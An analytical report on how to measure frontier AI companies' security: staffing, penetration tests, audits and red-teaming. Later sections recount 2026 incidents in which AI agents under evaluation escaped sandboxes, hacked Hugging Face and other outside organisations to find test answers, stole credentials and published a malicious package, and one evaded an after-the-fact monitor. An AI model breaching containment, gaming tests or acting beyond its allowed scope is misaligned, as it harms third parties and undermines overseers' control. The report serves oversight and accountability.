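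According to Anthropic, the transfer effort began in early April, months before the company disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the transfer as a new step. Anthropic published its account after the incidents, when it had an obvious interest in appearing to have acted early, but a roadmap entry dated 5 May partly supports that account. In the entry, Anthropic said it was concentrating resources on a broad hardening of its systems.

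The transfer is some evidence of commitment, because a company competing for customers gives up something when it stops building most new features, and more when researchers leave the work that produces its next model. Requiring teams to meet criteria before they return is also better than setting a fixed end date, since it stops managers from calling the work finished when time runs out. But a purely self-interested company might have done the same. Anthropic said its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the work protected customer data as well as model weights. Losing either would have been very expensive for the company.

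The surge could equally mean that Anthropic had invested too little before. The company acknowledged that its exposure had been growing faster than its defences. The resulting work included blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, retiring old configurations and reducing the number of accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. Several of these are familiar precautions. Anthropic needed about 150 more people to catch up, less than a year after saying that its staffing fulfilled its commitment.

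Both explanations are probably partly right. Anthropic said that its internal use of autonomous AI agents had outgrown its older access controls, and a company can't staff in advance for every such change. But its policy existed to prepare for rapid growth in AI capabilities, and a permanent team with some spare capacity might have made the surge smaller or unnecessary. The fairest reading may be that Anthropic was willing to give up a lot to fix a problem it had allowed to build up.

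The surge also delayed some longer-term security work. In the entry of 5 May, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September to speed up the broad hardening. By October it considered the phase broadly complete. It had built prototypes of isolated research systems to test how much they slowed people down, but had given less attention to the physical security that such systems would need. Counting the people who joined the hardening effort would therefore overstate the increase in total security work.

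Anthropic said most teams had met their criteria by early summer but did not say how many engineers stayed in security. If all 150 worked on the effort for three months, they contributed about 38 person-years, some of which went to reliability and privacy. In a hypothetical company of 5,000 people with a security share of 5.2%, a transfer of 150 would raise the share to 8.2% in April, and it would return to 5.2% by July. Someone who counted staff only at the end of each year would miss the increase, and a count in May would make it look permanent.

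Extra security staff also help only in the areas where managers assign them. Anthropic said that the effort had overlooked model testing, especially by outside organisations, and the July incidents happened in an outside organisation's test environment. The company has since promised to redouble its work on security. It has not yet completed its broad hardening goal, which has a target date of July 2027.

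### How automation weakens the measure

Headcount is most useful when security work requires a predictable amount of human labour, and AI is making that amount harder to predict. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it expects models "to soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, AI systems at OpenAI already triage almost all initial security alerts before they reach human analysts. People remain responsible for high-impact decisions.

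Triage means sorting alerts into those that need attention and those that don't. A large company's monitoring software produces a huge number of alerts, for example when an employee logs in from a new country, and most are harmless. Suppose a company receives 10,000 alerts a day and an analyst needs five minutes for each. Triage would take 833 hours a day, which is the work of about 104 analysts on eight-hour shifts. If an AI system dismisses 98% of the alerts and analysts spend 15 minutes on each of the remaining 200, they need 50 hours, which is the work of a little over six analysts.

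The company could then cut almost 100 security jobs without examining fewer alerts. If the AI system is as accurate as the analysts were, the company is no less protected, and it may be better protected because the alerts that people still review get three times as much attention. But the measure would suggest a sharp fall in security investment. A rival that kept all 104 analysts would look far more committed to security, though it might just be slower to adopt better tools.

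Automation could also make a company less safe. If the AI system wrongly dismisses the one alert that came from a real intruder, no analyst will see it. Human analysts make this mistake too, but different people tend to miss different things, whereas many copies of one model may all miss the same attack. "Almost all" describes how much of the sorting AI does, but not how well it does it. A better test would be to stage realistic attacks and record how many the system passes on to a person.

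AI can already outperform people at some related tasks. In October 2026, Anthropic compared an automated system for attacking its biological weapons filters with the outside participants in its bug bounties. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 cases and tied it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months. Anthropic designed and judged the comparison itself, and the task was to defeat a model's safeguards, not to break into a company. Still, a count of human testers would now leave out much of the testing that Anthropic can do.

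A company still needs some minimum number of people. When OpenAI's monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Someone who knows how to judge the alert and has the authority to stop an expensive training run therefore has to be available at all hours. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, before holidays and illness. The number of such posts a company fills around the clock may soon be more informative than its total security headcount.

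Automated monitoring can also create more work than the remaining people can handle. Anthropic had this problem in a related area, when it checked its training tasks for flaws that let a model cheat. AI reviewed the tasks, and people decided what to do about the ones it flagged. By spring 2026, Anthropic said, problems were arriving faster than staff could fix them or filter them out. In some cases, reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

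## What a third-party penetration test shows

In a penetration test, hired experts try to break into a company's systems. The result is better evidence of how the company would do against an attacker than a count of its security staff, which shows only how many people could defend it. However, the company usually keeps the detailed result private, and most outsiders see only a certificate, a short letter or a sentence on a website. The value of this evidence depends on which systems the company let the testers attack, how good the testers were and who decided what to publish.

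### From scoping to the customer letter

Suppose an AI company sells its models through a website and an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the models. The company hires two testers for ten working days and first agrees with them on the scope. It includes the website and the API but leaves out the servers that hold the model weights, because an accident there could interrupt an expensive training run.

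The company could instead have given the testers a goal, such as using any company system to reach a harmless marked file placed next to the weights. That would have been a better test of whether the weights could be stolen, since a thief would use the easiest route, but it would have taken longer and carried more risk of disruption.

The two sides then write rules of engagement, which cover things like permitted hours, forbidden methods and whom to call if something breaks. Each restriction rules out something a real attacker could do. If the testers are not allowed to send fake emails to employees, a clean result is no evidence that employees would recognise such emails.

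The company also decides how much to tell the testers. They might get only its name (a black-box test), a few accounts and some documents (grey-box), or full designs and source code (white-box). An intelligence service can spend a year learning how a network fits together, while these testers have ten days, so a black-box test is less realistic than it sounds. Giving the testers the designs partly makes up for the difference in time. If the company's defenders know the dates of the test, it can show whether the testers could get in, but not whether anyone would have noticed them in an ordinary week.

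According to Brundage and colleagues, testers go beyond a checklist to look for unexpected failures and combine subtle weaknesses to reach a concrete goal, such as stealing sensitive data. For example, they might find an old account that nobody closed and use it to get into a server where an engineer once saved a password. Each mistake looks minor on its own, so the company's staff may have given both a low priority for repair.

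In their report, the testers rank the flaws by severity, describe the attack routes they used and recommend repairs. The company normally sees a draft first, and can correct errors or press the testers to rate a serious flaw as moderate.

The company either repairs each flaw or accepts the risk. The testers may then do a retest, usually checking only the flaws they reported the first time. A successful retest therefore shows that those repairs work, but the system may still have other serious flaws. A report with a dozen serious findings, all since repaired, can be a better sign than a report with none if the first test was thorough and the second was rushed.

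Customers who ask about a penetration test often get a short summary letter. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary*, an entry on its compliance website, offers such a summary for a test of OpenAI. According to the entry, the summary describes the tests and their scope but gives no details of flaws or findings. The reporting dates run from 11 to 15 December 2023, one working week, and Salesforce last updated the entry in November 2024, when the test was almost a year old. For an outside view of how OpenAI repairs flaws, the entry refers readers to the SOC 2 report.

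### SOC 2, ISO 27001 and tests of model behaviour

A SOC 2 report is a licensed accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls, the rules and mechanisms the company uses to limit risk, such as a quarterly review of who can log in to what. The criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, according to the website The State of AI. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

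METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published a complete audit report, *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025), on the platform where it runs those tests. The auditor concluded that METR's controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025, provided that they operated effectively and that Amazon, whose cloud service hosts the platform, applied its own controls. The auditor did not check either condition. METR wrote the description of the system, selected the criteria and left its developers' experimental environments out of scope. The report covers only security, one of the five categories that a SOC 2 report can cover. None of this is improper, but someone would have to read the report to learn it.

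METR's security commitments in the report include running penetration tests on its production environment. An auditor can confirm that a company has such a control without trying to break in.

An accredited certification body issues an ISO 27001 certificate to confirm that a company has a working management system for identifying its security risks, choosing controls and improving them, within a stated scope. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists a certificate for its API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. It also offers a SOC 2 Type 2 report covering July 2025 to June 2026, a period twice as long as the previous report's. Neither entry mentions the systems on which OpenAI trains unreleased models, so readers can't assume that either document covers them.

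Badges listed together can also differ in strength as evidence. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* lists CSA STAR Level 1, a self-assessment under a cloud-security scheme. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it held Level 2, which required an audit.

A penetration test checks a company's defences against intruders, while other outside tests examine how its models behave. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI companies, describes three uses for outside tests of models: checking the developer's own evaluations, testing the model with different methods, and adding expertise that the developer lacks. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI had outside groups test abilities such as deceiving people, planning laboratory work and carrying out cyberattacks, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). A finding that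 GPT-5 was bad at cyberattacks would not show whether an attacker could steal the model from OpenAI's network.

| Evidence | What it attests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | What particular testers achieved within the scope on particular dates | Other systems, other methods and later changes |
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Suitable design of controls on one date | Whether the controls work in practice |
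| SOC 2 Type 2 | Design and operation of controls over a period | Whether a skilled attacker could get around them |
| ISO 27001 | A functioning system for managing security risks | How strong any single defence is |
| Outside test of a model | What the model did, or could do, under test | Whether the company can protect the model |

These documents are still useful. A company that reviews its accounts every quarter will probably close the forgotten one that the testers exploited in the example. The documents can't replace a penetration test, but two weeks of attacks show little about whether staff follow the rules for the rest of the year.

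### What AI companies promise and publish

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' voluntary policies for managing catastrophic risks. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive process for outsiders to verify that their security measures were sufficient, and each scored 25% on that point. OpenAI, for example, required independent security audits for models that reach its "High" level of dangerous capability but gave no detail for the "Critical" level above it.

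Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, promises an independent penetration test before significant model releases. *The Cohere Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (Cohere, 2025) says that the test will "validate the security of containers and models". A container packages a model with the software needed to run it, and many of Cohere's customers run containers on their own machines. The promise therefore covers the product that customers receive, but it does not clearly cover the computers on which Cohere trains its models and stores the originals.

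The promise also leaves Cohere a lot of discretion. The framework doesn't define a significant release, name the testers or specify what happens if they find a serious flaw just before launch. Cohere's stated threshold for releasing a model is that its evaluations and tests show no significant regressions from the previous version. Read literally, that would allow Cohere to release a new model with a flaw the old one had, though Cohere also says it patches weaknesses before major releases.

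Cohere had the lowest overall score of the twelve companies, 8%, even though its promise of a penetration test before release is unusually concrete. Most of the 65 criteria cover other subjects, such as how much risk the company will accept and who can overrule its executives. Stelling and colleagues also graded what the companies had written down, which may differ from what they do.

According to Cohere's *Trust Center*, an outside firm tests the company's production network and applications at least once a year, and Cohere tracks critical and high-risk findings until it resolves them. The site also lists the latest API and web-application test reports. Outsiders can therefore see how often the tests happen and roughly what they cover, but the site itself doesn't name the testers or show what they found.

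Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard was more specific about the quality of the testers. It called for periodic, broadly scoped, independent testing by "industry-renowned" experts who had won recognition in competitions. When Anthropic activated the standard in May 2025, it said outside audits of its first design for the controls had identified important improvements. It promised to keep hiring penetration testers to attack its infrastructure and products, and to do so more often. It did not name the testers or say what they had achieved. The February 2026 rewrite removed these expectations along with the rest of the standard.

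OpenAI's public statements about penetration testing appear to have become less specific. In one version of its security page, OpenAI said that its API and business plans underwent regular third-party penetration testing. That version is apparently older, because it uses the former product name ChatGPT Team. The current page mentions testing by "a team of security experts" and validation by independent auditors. OpenAI may still hire outside testers, but it no longer says so on this page.

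One security firm, SpecterOps (2026), has said publicly that its years of work with red teams and defenders at large organisations included work with OpenAI. It said this when OpenAI admitted it to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to advanced cyber models. The firm did not describe a particular test, its scope or its outcome. None of these companies' documents gives a budget for testing.

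### Why the budget is a poor measure

A published budget for penetration tests would be hard to interpret, because the price of a test depends on its scope, its length and the skill of the testers. Suppose a standard tester costs $2,000 a day and an exceptional one $5,000 (both figures are invented). A company that reports a $100,000 budget could have bought 50 days of the first or 20 days of the second. It could have spread the 50 days over 100 systems, at half a day each, which is enough to find obvious mistakes, or spent ten days on each of the five systems closest to the model weights.

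A company can also get more for its money by giving the testers source code and network diagrams at the start. They can then spend their first week looking for flaws instead of working out what systems the company owns. A company that spends $60,000 on such a test may learn more than one that spends $100,000 without sharing this information.

A very small budget is more informative than a large one, because it can rule out some claims. If the ten professionals in RAND's SL3 operation worked for three months, their work would take about 600 working days and cost $1.2 million at the invented standard rate. An SL4 operation, with 100 specialists for a year, would take more than 20,000 working days. Testers don't need to repeat all of that work, because the company can give them information that attackers would have to discover. But a company that claimed to have simulated a foreign intelligence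 agency for $50,000 would not be credible. Brundage and colleagues warn that simulating more capable attackers is harder and more expensive.

### How much a clean report is worth

A clean report should reassure people only to the extent that the test would have found a serious hole if one existed. If an observer thinks beforehand that a company is 80% likely to have a serious hole, meaning one that would let an attacker reach the model weights, then 80 out of 100 such companies would have one. A weak test that finds the hole 30% of the time would find it at 24 of those 80 companies. The other 56 would get clean reports, as would the 20 companies without a hole. Of the 76 companies with clean reports, 56 would still have a hole, so a clean report should lower the observer's estimate only from 80% to about 74%.

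A strong test that finds the hole 90% of the time will catch 72 companies and miss 8. Only 28 companies then get clean reports, and 8 of them have a hole, or about 29%. In general, if p is the probability of a hole beforehand and d is the probability that the test finds it, then

probability of a hole after a clean report = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The formula assumes that testers never report a hole that isn't there, which is reasonable if they have to demonstrate it.

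The same formula shows what happens when a company limits the scope or repeats the test:

| Test, starting from an 80% chance of a hole | Chance of finding the hole | Chance of a hole after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| One weak test | 30% | 74% |
| Strong test, but half the places where the hole could be are out of scope | 45% | 69% |
| Two weak tests by teams that tend to miss different things | 51% | 66% |
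| One strong test with full scope | 90% | 29% |

Halving the scope of the strong test removes most of its value. A second weak test helps a little, but only if the teams work differently, because two teams that use the same tools on the same systems tend to miss the same vulnerabilities.

The starting estimate also matters a lot. If a company has only a 20% chance of a serious hole, a clean result from the weak test lowers that chance to about 15%, while a clean result from the strong test lowers it to about 2%. After a weak test, an observer's estimate therefore still depends mostly on what they already believed about the company.

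Nobody outside the company knows what share of its weaknesses the testers find, and the company may not know either. It could get a rough estimate by leaving some known weaknesses in place, or planting harmless ones, without telling the testers. If they found three out of ten, the company should not be much reassured that they found nothing else. Publishing that ratio would reveal much less to attackers than publishing the flaws, and outsiders would learn more from it than from a budget.

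Brundage and colleagues describe the same asymmetry. If testers break in easily, the defences are unlikely to withstand a real attacker with similar skill and resources. But a real attacker might succeed where testers failed, especially a state that can devote far more effort. They also note that testers can find critical flaws that highly qualified in-house teams have missed, so a company's confidence in its own engineers is no reason to skip the test.

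A clean result also becomes weaker evidence over time, because the company changes its software and attackers get better tools. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a security sprint in which the company mobilised more than 250 people and used its latest cyber models to find and fix flaws in software already in use across its systems. An earlier test that missed those flaws would have looked as reassuring as a test of software that had none. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically once those assumptions stop being true. For a penetration test, that could mean that the letter reporting the result expires when the company replaces the system that controls access to its weights.

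### When the company chooses, pays and edits

In a typical penetration test, the company being tested picks and pays the testers, sets the scope, comments on the draft report and decides what to release. This causes little trouble while the report stays inside the company. A security chief who wants to find flaws has reason to hire good testers and listen to them, and testers who find nothing risk looking like a waste of money. A conflict of interest arises when the company uses the report to reassure customers or regulators, because it then benefits from a clean result even if its systems are not secure.

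A summary of a penetration test can mislead people even if the testers don't lie. They might agree to leave out the worst finding because the company has promised to fix it, or because they hope for next year's contract.

A company can mislead people even with honest tests. Suppose it hires three unrelated firms, each with a 30% chance of finding a hole if there is one, and publishes only a clean report. If there is a hole, there is a 97% chance that at least one firm will miss it. An observer who initially thought a hole was about 80% likely should barely change that estimate if they know about the selection, but would lower it to 74% if they don't.

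OpenAI's arrangements for outside tests of its models show how much control a company can keep. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the result, which removes the crudest incentive to favor the company. But it reviews and approves assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. The contract excerpts it has released require written approval before publication and make the terms of the agreement confidential. Some of this is necessary to protect unreleased models, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the excerpts. Still, an assessor who can reach any conclusion may not be free to publish it. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve frameworks included a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

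SpecterOps also has other business with OpenAI. It joined OpenAI's access programme in April 2026. In June, SpecterOps (2026) announced in *SpecterOps and OpenAI* that it was also working with OpenAI to bring AI tools to its customers, and advertised a joint training workshop. Readers would need to know about this partnership if OpenAI ever used a SpecterOps report as public evidence. These ties don't suggest that SpecterOps's security work is biased, and knowing a client well can make testers more effective.

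The client chooses and pays the accounting firm behind a SOC 2 report, so The State of AI is too generous when it claims that the firm "has no stake in the result". Brundage and colleagues give the example of Enron, an American energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to stop its fraud. Enron was paying Andersen about $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen risked losing both fees if it was strict.

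The paper proposes several safeguards for audits of AI companies. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditing and the AI industry would have to observe a cooling-off period. A separate body, like the one that inspects financial auditors in the United States, would check the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

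Changing who pays would address the problem most directly. For example, companies could pay into a common fund, which a regulator could use to assign each company a tester. But few people can test the defences of a frontier AI company well, and many of them already work for one. Strict rules against past relationships could leave the job to independent testers who lack the skill to find much. To limit that risk, a company could still choose its tester from an accredited list but let an outsider approve the scope and the public summary.

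### Threat-led testing in finance

Financial regulators already use a system much like this. The Bank of England launched CBEST, its programme for testing important financial firms, in 2014. The European Central Bank followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common framework for such tests across the European Union. In both, specialists first gather threat intelligence by studying who would want to attack a particular bank and how those attackers operate. Testers then imitate the attackers against the live systems the bank depends on. Only a small group of employees knows about the test, so it also shows whether the bank's defenders notice the attack and how they respond.

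The EU has since made this kind of testing mandatory for financial firms that regulators select. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, these firms must run a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, unless their regulator changes the frequency. The test must cover several or all of the firm's critical or important functions on live systems, and the regulator must validate the scope. The detailed rules require the active attack phase to last at least 12 weeks.

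DORA also requires testers to have proven expertise, insurance and either accreditation or a formal code of conduct. The largest banks must use outside testers. Other firms can sometimes use their own staff if the regulator approves, but they must bring in outside testers for every third test and always get their threat intelligence from outside. After the test, the firm gives the regulator a summary of the findings and a plan to fix the problems.

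In an equivalent test of an AI company, the regulator could refuse a scope that left out the servers holding the weights. Intelligence specialists would identify which criminals or foreign agencies wanted the company's models, and testers would imitate them without the defenders' knowledge for months, rather than the ten days of the engagement described earlier. All of this would raise d in the formula. The company also could not quietly commission three tests and show the regulator only the best one.

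Even in finance, the firm pays for the test, and the regulator certifies only that the test followed the rules, not that the firm is secure. The public doesn't see the findings. Regulators also need enough expertise to challenge a bank's choice of scope, and few governments have that expertise for AI companies. Testing live systems is also risky, because a mistake at an AI company could expose the weights that the test was supposed to protect.

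Brundage and colleagues want active attacks to be a core part of AI audits that deal with security or misuse. They list CBEST and TIBER-EU among the codified standards for penetration testing, but argue that creativity and realism matter more than static checklists. Testers, they say, can think like attackers while working with the company on repairs over several rounds. They also want legal protection for researchers who test in good faith, and they argue that outside tests should add to a company's own security work rather than replace it.

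They also think that findings should eventually become public so that other companies can learn from them. The Bank of England has set a partial precedent by publishing anonymised accounts of the weaknesses that CBEST tests commonly reveal. But there are only a handful of frontier AI companies, so readers could often guess which one a finding described. A regulator could reduce the harm from publishing a weakness by waiting until every company had repaired it.

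## Red teams and the amount of testing a company does

A security red team's exercise tests whether a company's defenders notice an attack, whereas a penetration test produces a list of flaws. Almost nobody at the company knows the exercise is happening, as in the threat-led tests of banks. Comparing the attackers' record of what they did and when with the defenders' record of what they saw shows how long a real thief could have worked undetected. The exercise is a poor way to find every flaw, because the team may spend weeks on one route and ignore dozens of other flaws.

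In model red-teaming, a finding is a reply or action that the model's safeguards should have prevented. One person can make hundreds of attempts in a day and a program can make millions, whereas a security red team might run three campaigns a year.

Companies also run capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, often with its safeguards switched off. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A developer can learn from a high score that the model could be dangerous, but not how well its safeguards work.

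Companies don't always keep these activities apart. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic thanked two government institutes for testing its model safeguards and said their work had "materially improved the security of our systems". A reader could easily take "systems" to mean the company's computers. Some newer work falls between the two activities because it uses models as attackers against the company itself. Anthropic has unreleased models try to break out of the isolated environments it runs them in, and Help Net Security reports that OpenAI uses models to search its own systems for possible attack paths.

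A total that combines both kinds of testing is therefore almost useless for comparing companies. Two companies could each truthfully report 10,000 hours of red-teaming, even if one spent 9,000 hours trying to defeat its chatbot's safeguards and 1,000 hours attacking its own network, while the other did the reverse.

### What the effort figures leave out

Even when a company says which activity it means, the usual figures omit most of what determines the quality of the work:

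| Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| People | Their skill, how long they worked and what they had access to |
| Hours | How much time went on waiting for access or repeating familiar attacks |
| Attempts | How much the attempts differed, and who chose the targets |
| Number of evaluations | How many distinct exercises there were, whether they worked as intended and whether anyone supervised them |

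None of the four shows whether the company repaired what the testers found.

The access testers get can matter more than how many testers there are. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limits. A total of testing hours can therefore include time spent waiting for the limit to reset, counted the same as time spent reading the company's source code.

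The number of evaluations a company reports depends on what it counts as one. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with a set of 40 exercises. If it ran each one 100 times, it could report 4,000 evaluations without adding any new exercises. In a later test, one of its models scanned roughly 9,000 targets in a single run, which a company could report as one evaluation or as 9,000 attempts.

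Some tests may also be impossible to pass. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit software flaws. Before July 2026, 198 of the tasks (22%) had not been solved by any OpenAI model.

Developers report outside tests in system cards, the documents on testing and risk that they publish with new models. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in September that OpenAI had cited evaluations by the security testing firm Irregular in its system cards for four models, including GPT-5, and that Anthropic had used Irregular's scoring framework to assess the cyber risks of Claude 4. Hiring a specialist firm shows some effort, but readers can't learn from a citation in a system card how well the firm contained the models it was testing.

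### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards off. The models ran as agents, which could use tools and take many steps without a person directing them. The tests took place in sandboxes, isolated computers that OpenAI believed were cut off from the internet. The agents exploited flaws in OpenAI's systems to get online, then looked for solutions to the tests at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

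The agents gained nothing from the incident. OpenAI found that most of them already had the right answers by cheating, but mistakenly believed that the grading software would also check how they had got them. Of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

OpenAI had several chances to notice that something was wrong:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What happened next |
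|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had gained administrator access to an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
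| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says, more mildly, that in hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The alert of 27 June is the most telling example. The software detected the activity and the responders correctly traced it to an evaluation, but they let the evaluation continue, a decision that more monitoring tools would not have corrected.

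OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. It also moved its research workloads into stronger sandboxes, restricted their internet access and devoted more computing power to monitoring models' written reasoning.

### Anthropic's review of its evaluations

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of three outside organisations.

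Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The earliest breach was in April. Anthropic found all three within a day of starting its review on 23 July. When it published its account a week later, it had made contact with two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

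Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while collecting records for METR. They recorded a fourth breach by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The breach had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents as severe. The new total was about 3,400 times the earlier one, mostly because it included training runs, other kinds of evaluation and the logs of helper agents. A company could therefore make its testing look more thorough by choosing what to count.

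Anthropic has said it monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. It did not give the sample size. With six harmful runs among 141,006, a random 1% sample would have about a 6% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. The review would then also have to flag the run as harmful. When Anthropic tested its new after-the-fact monitors on the known incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 run because the monitor classified the targets as simulated, based on the model's written reasoning.

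Each of the harmful runs involved 10 to 34 hours of activity, so live supervision would have had plenty of time to work. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, but it built them after learning what to look for.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It kept external evaluations of unreleased models on hold while it built a monitor that can block an action, end the test and alert a person. By 31 August it had resumed them under new rules for its partners. By default, tests must run without internet access, and the partner should verify this before every evaluation. Partners should also check that each exercise has a solution, tell the model which systems it may attack, and monitor runs as they happen.

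Anthropic's count of external cyber evaluations would have dropped during the halt, while the company was improving its supervision of them. A ranking of companies by volume of testing would therefore have scored Anthropic lower during the halt than in the months when nobody noticed the breaches.

The incidents also changed Anthropic's view of its models. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. Its earlier system cards had described milder forms of both problems, but its tests before release had not shown that they could be this severe.

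### One testing firm and several developers

All four of Anthropic's breaches happened in environments built by Irregular. Models from OpenAI and Meta also broke into outside organisations during tests with the firm, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The Hugging Face attack was separate, because it began in OpenAI's own environment.

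Three companies' system cards provide less independent evidence when the same firm tested for all three. Irregular's mistake affected all three companies, and none caught it at the time. Irregular had a good reputation and prominent clients, so each developer may have assumed that the firm, or another client, had checked the basics.

Irregular said that the incidents shared one cause and involved no sandbox escape or sophisticated attack. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the firm had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected, and its later account of its investigation did not give the total number of incidents.

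In that account, Irregular argued that ordinary monitoring tools produce many false alarms when the models are supposed to be attacking something. This is a real difficulty, since an attack on the practice target can look much like an attack on a stranger. Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec replied, in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, that Irregular should have solved this before selling its services. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that the firm gave no dates, named no one responsible for the fixes and provided no criteria by which outsiders could check them. The UK AI Security Institute did better when one of its own tests went wrong that summer. It named the models, said how many incidents there were and when it detected them, and committed to an independent review.

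### How much blame the companies deserve

Ciaran Martin, the former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson of Bloomberg, "A lot of people from a cybersecurity perspective will see that as sloppy." He added that an ordinary cybersecurity company could be sued for similar mistakes, because such firms routinely handle dangerous software in sandboxes and have to make sure the sandboxes work. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, called the mistakes negligence and said neither company had initially detected the breaches itself.

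Williams's criticism fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. Anthropic did not know that its models had attacked anyone until it went looking. OpenAI's monitoring detected its agents' activity inside the company more than once, but Hugging Face discovered the break-in on its servers before OpenAI knew of it.

Anthropic deserves some credit for searching its own records, telling the victims and publishing what it found, including, later, the flaws in its first account. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Bloomberg that "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them", and that nobody knows how common such hacking is. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have supervised its tests well, or may never have searched. METR (2026) gives a small example of a more useful statement. It said that it had made an initial scan of its own evaluations and had no evidence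 of agents hacking third parties, which at least tells readers that it looked.

Still, the critics are right about the basic failure. Checking that a test machine has no internet connection is easy and routine. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment, and it ran a very large number of tests this way.

### Better measures of red-team work

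A company could report the share of serious flaws that it repaired by a stated deadline. If a red team finds 20 serious flaws and the company repairs 18 within 90 days, the share is 90%. Managers could raise the share to 100% by reclassifying the other two as moderate, so the red team should set the severity. It should also retest the repairs.

Repeat findings, meaning serious flaws with the same underlying cause as an earlier one, are harder to explain away. After the outage that began on 4 July, OpenAI closed the route it knew about, but by 8 July the agents had reached the internet through a different flaw in the same internal service. OpenAI had repaired the first flaw but not the underlying cause, a service that connected supposedly isolated machines to the outside world.

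The time until defenders notice an attack is probably the most valuable figure, but it needs a careful definition. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet by 26 May, and a team noticed at around that time, but OpenAI first took the service offline 40 days later, on 5 July. The time should therefore be measured until somebody acts to end the attack, not just until an alert appears. The company also has to include the attacks that nobody noticed. If defenders catch six of ten exercises in a median of four hours, reporting only the four hours would hide a 40% failure rate.

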